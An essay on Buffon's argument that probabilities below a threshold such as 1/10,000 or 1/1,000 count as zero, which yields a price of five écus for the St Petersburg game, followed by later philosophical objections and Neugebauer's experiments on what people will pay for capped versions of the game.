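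## Buffon's threshold for negligible probabilities and the price of five écus

Buffon also had an argument for five écus that considers a single game and needs no trials. In it, he applies his rule that very small probabilities count as zero. If Peter leaves out the longest games for this reason, only a few terms of half an écu remain in the sum.

### A risk that men of 56 do not fear

To find out how small a chance has to be to be negligible, Buffon considered the fear of death, which he thought affects people more than any other fear. His mortality tables gave odds of 10,189 to 1 that a man of 56 would live through the next day. A healthy man of that age has experience and mature judgement, yet he does not worry about dying within 24 hours. Buffon concluded that a chance this small should not affect anyone. He rounded it to 1/10,000 and used that as the threshold for every hope and fear.

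Buffon illustrates this with a lottery that has one prize and 10,000 losing tickets. Someone who buys a ticket, he says, has no more reason to hope for the prize than to fear dying that day. Buffon would bet at even odds that a person who bought a ticket every day would die before winning. The bet is reasonable because the two daily chances are nearly equal and the risk of death rises with age, but it makes sense only if both chances are greater than zero.

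Buffon had sent the idea to Daniel Bernoulli, who replied on 19 March 1762. Bernoulli approved of the method but thought it gave a threshold of 1/100,000, because people who are already ill do fear death. Buffon conceded that the tables mix the sick with the healthy. He thought the odds for a healthy man were perhaps a little better than 10,000 to 1, though he gave no figures, and added that even a tenfold difference would not affect his main conclusions. Bernoulli probably had the better argument, since most people who die on a given day were presumably ill the day before.

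The *Essai* also answers two objections. The first is that a man who receives a large deposit from a friend makes a written note of it the same day, as if he might die in the night. Buffon replies that the man does this for the owner's peace of mind, not out of fear. But the note could not reassure the owner if there were really no chance of a sudden death. The second objection is that hope and fear are feelings, which need not follow probabilities. Buffon replies that he is measuring the reasons for these feelings, not the feelings. This reply weakens his derivation, because his only evidence for 1/10,000 is that men of 56 feel no fear.

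### How the threshold produces five écus

A threshold of 1/10,000 gives a price of 6.5 écus, not five. A game of 13 tosses has a probability of 1/8,192, which is above the threshold, and a game of 14 tosses has a probability of 1/16,384, which is below it. The first 13 terms therefore remain, each worth half an écu.

Buffon argues that because the fear of death is much stronger than other feelings, people should disregard other hopes and fears at a higher probability than they disregard the risk of death. He sets this higher threshold at 1/1,000. Even the weakest man, he writes, could calmly draw lots if there were one ticket of death among 10,000 tickets of life, and a strong man could do so with one among 1,000. In the game, the tenth term has a probability of 1/1,024. Buffon drops all the terms after it, which leaves ten terms worth half an écu each, or five écus in total.

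Strictly, Buffon should also have dropped the tenth term, since its probability, 1/1,024, is less than 1/1,000. That would lower the price to 4.5 écus. His figure of five écus is correct, however, if the threshold applies to the chance of winning *at least* a given sum. Peter wins at least 512 écus with probability 1/512, which is above the threshold, and at least 1,024 écus with probability 1/1,024, which is below it.

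Buffon does not say that he meant this, but the same choice explains a discrepancy in Nicolas Bernoulli's letters. In 1728, Bernoulli left out every payout with a probability of 1/32 or less, including the payout of 16 coins, and got a price of two coins. In April 1732, Neugebauer reports, he kept the payout of 16 and got 2.5. The table gives the price both ways for each threshold. The threshold of 1/128 comes from the French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert, who thought in 1764 that nobody would want to risk much on so small a chance.

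| Threshold | Proposed by | Price if it applies to each payout separately, in écus | Price if it applies to the chance of that payout or more, in écus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | Nicolas Bernoulli | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1/128 | D'Alembert | 3 | 3.5 |
| 1/1,000 | Buffon, for this game | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1/10,000 | Buffon, in general | 6.5 | 7 |
| 1/100,000 | Daniel Bernoulli | 8 | 8.5 |

(The thresholds of 1/32 and 1/128 also exclude a chance exactly equal to them.)

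Halving the threshold adds only half an écu. Buffon was partly right that Bernoulli's correction changes little, because the price stays below the ten écus he thought no sensible man would give. But even on the more favourable reading, the price is exactly five écus only if the threshold lies between 1/1,024 and 1/512. Buffon already had his price when he chose 1/1,000, and he had no data to support the change from 1/10,000, so the agreement is weak support for five écus.

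Buffon's reason for raising the threshold is also a problem. If a weaker fear justifies a higher threshold, a stronger hope should justify a lower one, so the threshold should fall as the payouts double with each toss.

The threshold and the trials also concern different bets. The chance that a single game lasts eleven tosses or more is 1/1,024, but the chance that at least one of 2,048 games lasts that long is 86 per cent. Someone about to play Buffon's whole series could not sensibly ignore the possibility of such a game, even though none occurred in it.

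### The moral value of money

Buffon also used the price of five écus to work out the moral value of money. He assumed that doubling a sum always multiplies its benefit by the same number *r*, and looked for the *r* that makes the game worth five:

1/2 + *r*/4 + *r*²/8 + *r*³/16 + … = 1/(2 − *r*) = 5, so *r* = 9/5.

Payouts of 1, 2, 4 and 8 écus then have moral values of 1, 9/5, 81/25 and 729/125. If a fortune of 10,000 livres counts in full, one of 20,000 counts as 18,000, one of 160,000 as about 105,000, and one of 320,000 as about 189,000, so 32 times as much money is worth only about 19 times as much to its owner.

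Buffon calls this estimate "independent of any assumption", but to get it he assumed both the price and the equal effect of every doubling. Since he chose 9/5 to produce five écus, the series cannot confirm that price. His trials could not measure the benefit of money either, because he averaged sums of money, and the average of 4.91 écus would have been the same whether the player was rich or poor.

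Reading the five in the equation as a price also confuses units, because it is an amount of benefit, measured so that one écu brings a benefit of one. On this scale, five écus bring a benefit of only about 3.9, and Peter would have to pay about 6.7 écus to give up a benefit of five. A price of five écus would require a ratio of about 1.71 instead of 1.8.

Buffon named both small probabilities and the moral value of money as causes of the paradox, yet he calculates the price of five écus from each one separately. If Peter applies the 9/5 series and also ignores every toss after the tenth, the game brings him a benefit of about 3.3, which is the benefit he would get from about four écus.

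The series is inconsistent with an earlier article of the *Essai*, in which two men, each with 100,000 livres, stake half their fortunes. Buffon compares the gain with the winner's new fortune and the loss with the loser's old one, so the winner gains a third and the loser loses a half. Hey and colleagues think he was the first whose theory of benefit gave losses more weight than gains. By the 9/5 series, the winner would be about 41 per cent better off and the loser 44 per cent worse off, a much smaller difference.

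A larger weakness is that the series makes the value of the game finite only because the payouts double. If they grow by a factor of about 2.27 or more with each toss, their moral value at least doubles and the sum is infinite again. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that the paradox returns in this way for any scale of benefit without an upper limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives this as the reason modern versions state the payouts in units of benefit. Buffon does say elsewhere that money beyond a certain amount adds nothing to happiness, which would answer Menger, but the 9/5 series has no such limit. The threshold avoids the objection because it leaves a finite number of terms however fast the payouts grow.

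### Reasons for ignoring tiny probabilities

For this reason, philosophers still debate the threshold. In 2019 Bradley Monton named the idea "Nicolausian discounting", after Nicolas Bernoulli. Under this rule, a person first sets small probabilities to zero and then chooses the option with the highest expected utility (expected value measured in benefit rather than money).

An example in Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* helps explain the appeal of a threshold like Buffon's. A donor can give either to a charity that will certainly save a thousand happy lives or to research with one chance in a billion billion of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, a million times the charity's. Yet the research will almost certainly achieve nothing, and it seems strange that a donor should have to prefer it.

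Nicholas Smith gave a more general argument in 2014, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. People applying decision theory already ignore outcomes with a probability of zero. Smith argues that no rule for practical decisions can require infinite precision, so they may also ignore outcomes whose probability falls within some margin above zero. The margin can differ from one gamble to another. The remaining probabilities must then be raised to add up to one. Raising the probabilities of Buffon's ten terms in proportion increases the price only from 5 to 5.005 écus.

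Under Smith's argument, people may ignore small chances but do not have to, so someone who paid a fortune for one St Petersburg game would break no rule of his. Buffon wanted to show that such a person makes a mistake.

### Objections and replies

Nobody has found a natural place for the threshold. An old treatise, *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, notes that Buffon and the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet arrived at very different fractions, and calls any such fraction arbitrary. In the twentieth century the mathematician Émile Borel proposed limits of 10⁻⁶ for human affairs, 10⁻¹⁵ for the earth and 10⁻⁵⁰ for the cosmos. Ignoring each payout whose own probability is below the limit would price the game at 9.5, 24.5 and 83 écus, respectively.

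One reply is that a convention can be arbitrary and still useful. Jakob Bernoulli, the uncle of Nicolas and Daniel, wanted magistrates to decide whether moral certainty meant 99/100 or 999/1,000, so that all judges would apply the same standard. Such a convention works for courts, which need a common rule, but Peter cannot use it to work out what a game is worth. Buffon thought he had found a natural limit in human behaviour, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia objects, men of 56 are not necessarily right to ignore a risk.

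Any exact threshold also creates a sudden jump in value. With Buffon's general figure, a 1/9,999 chance of winning a million écus has an expected value of about 100 écus, while a 1/10,001 chance of winning any sum is worth nothing. *Expected Value Fanaticism* uses this to argue against thresholds. A devil offers a dying person a series of exchanges, each of which slightly lowers the chance of more life but greatly increases the amount. Every exchange looks like an improvement, yet together they replace a guaranteed year of life with a tiny chance of something enormous. Anyone who uses a threshold to stop this must accept that at some point no increase in the prize can make up for a slight fall in its probability. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that people who exclude improbable states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between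 a bad outcome and a much worse one at the same risk.

Small risks also add up. A man with a 1/10,000 risk of dying each day has a 3.6 per cent chance of dying within a year and about a 31 per cent chance within ten years. If he counted the risk as zero each morning, he would never see a reason to make a will. A defender of the threshold can answer that the man should apply it to the whole period his decision covers. Smith's version allows this, because the threshold can vary and nobody has to ignore half a million one-in-a-million risks combined. But people then need a way to decide which risks to group together.

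In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao uses such series to argue for the opposite conclusion. He writes that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer a long series of decisions in which they always chose the highest expected value, and that this preference should guide single decisions too. The argument helps little with the St Petersburg game, because the average payoff never settles on a value.

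Condorcet also considers repetition, but he rejects expected value for a single game without setting any probability to zero. In *Élémens du calcul des probabilités*, he says that expected value should guide a player only if he can repeat the game often enough to have a nearly equal chance of winning or losing. He considers a version limited to 36 tosses, with payouts starting at one denier, a very small coin. The expected value is 18 deniers, but the seller might have to pay 2³⁵ deniers, or about 143 million livres. (The English translation prints a tenth of this.) The chance of that payout is about 1 in 69 billion, but many smaller payouts could also ruin him. Condorcet thinks no reasonable man would accept this danger for 18 deniers. He advises buyers to risk only sums whose loss hardly matters. This seems a better rule than Buffon's, since the buyer and the seller face the same probabilities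 but have very different amounts to lose.

Another problem is that any outcome can be divided into less probable ones. Every order of a shuffled pack of 52 cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, yet one of them must occur. Suppose a lottery has 20,000 tickets and each wins a slightly different prize of about 100 écus. A ticket's probability of winning any particular prize is 1/20,000, so Buffon's general rule would make the ticket worthless, although its owner is certain to win about 100 écus.

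The natural reply is to consider the chance of winning at least a given amount, as in the last column of the table of thresholds. In the lottery, the chance of winning at least the smallest prize is 1, so the ticket keeps its value. Philosophers call this rule tail discounting, because it ignores only the best and worst ends of the range of outcomes. Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that it does not make the threshold defensible. He claims that any precise procedure either again favours tiny chances of enormous payoffs or leads to circular preferences, where a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that thresholds that vary with the context face the same dilemma. Yoaav Isaacs had objected in 2016 that Smith's principles could commit people to taking any amount of risk for an arbitrarily small reward.

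Lara Buchak's 2013 proposal avoids a sudden jump by giving small probabilities less weight, for example by squaring them. If Peter weights each possible increase above the one écu he is sure to win by the square of its probability, the game is worth 1.5 écus. But payouts that quadruple with each toss make the game's value infinite again, so Buchak also has to accept that some probabilities are too small to matter.

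These objections show that a threshold is difficult to use as a general rule, and Buffon meant his to cover every hope and fear. None of them shows that Peter should pay more than five écus.

### What people will pay for shortened games

Buffon took his threshold from people's behaviour, and Neugebauer tested that behaviour in the St Petersburg game. He offered versions with different maximum payouts, starting at one euro. If people ignore long games, they should not pay more when he raises a maximum that is already high.

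He first held auctions among economics students in Hannover in 2007. The highest bidder bought the game at the second-highest bid and played it with his own money, so nobody could gain by bidding less than he thought the game was worth. Median bids were between 1.50 and 2.01 euros, whether the maximum was 250, 1,000 or 10,000 euros or there was no maximum. The differences were not statistically significant.

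Neugebauer used lower maximums to find where bids stop rising. Interviewers asked 361 people at a Hannover university restaurant for the highest price they would pay. Lecturers in Granada later ran auctions with 233 students. The expected values in the table follow from the rules.

| Maximum payout, in euros | Expected value | Median answer, Hannover survey | Median bid, Granada auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
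| 10 | 2.6 | 1.00 | – |
| 16 | 3.0 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 32 | 3.5 | 3.00 | 1.58 |
| 50 | 3.8 | 3.00 | – |
| 64 | 4.0 | – | 1.50 |
| 100 | 4.3 | 3.00 | – |
| 128 | 4.5 | – | 1.94 |
| 1,000 (Granada: 1,024) | 6.0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |

In both places people valued the 32-euro version significantly more than the 16-euro version, but Neugebauer found no significant differences among the versions from 32 euros upwards. He concludes that people ignore probabilities below 1/32, as Nicolas Bernoulli had supposed.

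The results fit this explanation but do not establish it. Most of the single comparisons had less than an even chance of detecting a small difference. Neugebauer gets a much higher chance by combining them, but he treats comparisons that share a group of participants as independent. The Granada medians also rise slightly, from 1.58 to 2.00 euros. Ignoring chances below 1/32 would still leave the game worth at least 2.5 euros, more than the median bid in any of these auctions, so something else must have lowered the bids. Neugebauer suggests an aversion to risk or loss. He also describes an experiment by James Cox and colleagues, who offered thirty people games with a maximum length of between one and nine tosses, each priced 25 cents below its expected value. Most of them refused, although these games involve no probability below 1/512.

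By Buffon's method, these students' behaviour would support a threshold of about 1/32 and a price of 2.5 écus. The interviewers in Hannover also offered each person the game for five euros, and only 23 of the 361 bought it. This was an imperfect test of Buffon's price, because only the 1,000-euro version had an expected value above five euros. But 80 of the 99 people who had just said they would pay five euros or more declined.
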